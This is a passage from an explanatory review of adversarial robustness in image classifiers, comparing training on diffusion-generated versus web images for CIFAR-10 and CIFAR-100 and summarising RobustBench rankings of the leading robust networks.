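Choosing among images from a good generator has added little. Wang and colleagues kept the 1 million of 5 million images that a classifier was most confident about, and did only 0.2 points better than Nieth and colleagues did with a random million.

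### Generated images against web photographs

No study in this line of work trained the same network in the same way on equal numbers of web and generated images. The closest comparison is between the networks in the 2020 study by Gowal and colleagues, which used web images (500,000 for CIFAR-10), and those of Wang and colleagues, which used generated images. Both groups used TRADES and weight averaging, but their training schedules differed.

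| Target and network | Web images | 1 million EDM images | 50 million EDM images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet 28-10 | 62.8% | 63.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet 70-16 | 65.9% | 65.5% | 70.7% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet 70-16 | 36.9% | 38.7% | 42.7% |

The smaller network scored 62.8% on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 EDM images, the same as with web images, and 60.7% with a million older DDPM images. Per image, the best generated images of 2022 were therefore about as useful for CIFAR-10 as selected web images, and those of 2020 were less useful. The large gains in the last column come from using more images and training longer. Tiny Images contains too few relevant images to have matched that quantity.

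Certified accuracy followed a similar pattern. Sehwag and colleagues reached 66.2% with 10 million generated images, compared with 63.8% for Carmon and colleagues' network with 500,000 web images, but they used 20 times as many images.

### The leading classifiers

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is the standard ranking of robust classifiers. In the list of models that comes with its software, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 is 73.71%, with a standard accuracy of 93.68%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained that model, a Wide ResNet 94-16, for a 2024 study of how robustness scales. Their Wide ResNet 82-8 ranks third at 71.59%, ahead of the network with which Wang and colleagues set the record in 2023, which is twice as wide.

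The networks that Wang and colleagues trained on EDM images rank fifth and tenth. Rebuffi and colleagues' 2021 network, which held the record among networks trained with outside photographs when Wang and colleagues published, ranks eleventh with 66.56%. A Wide ResNet 70-16 from 2020, trained on CIFAR-10 alone, scores 57.14%, more than 16 points below the top-ranked network.
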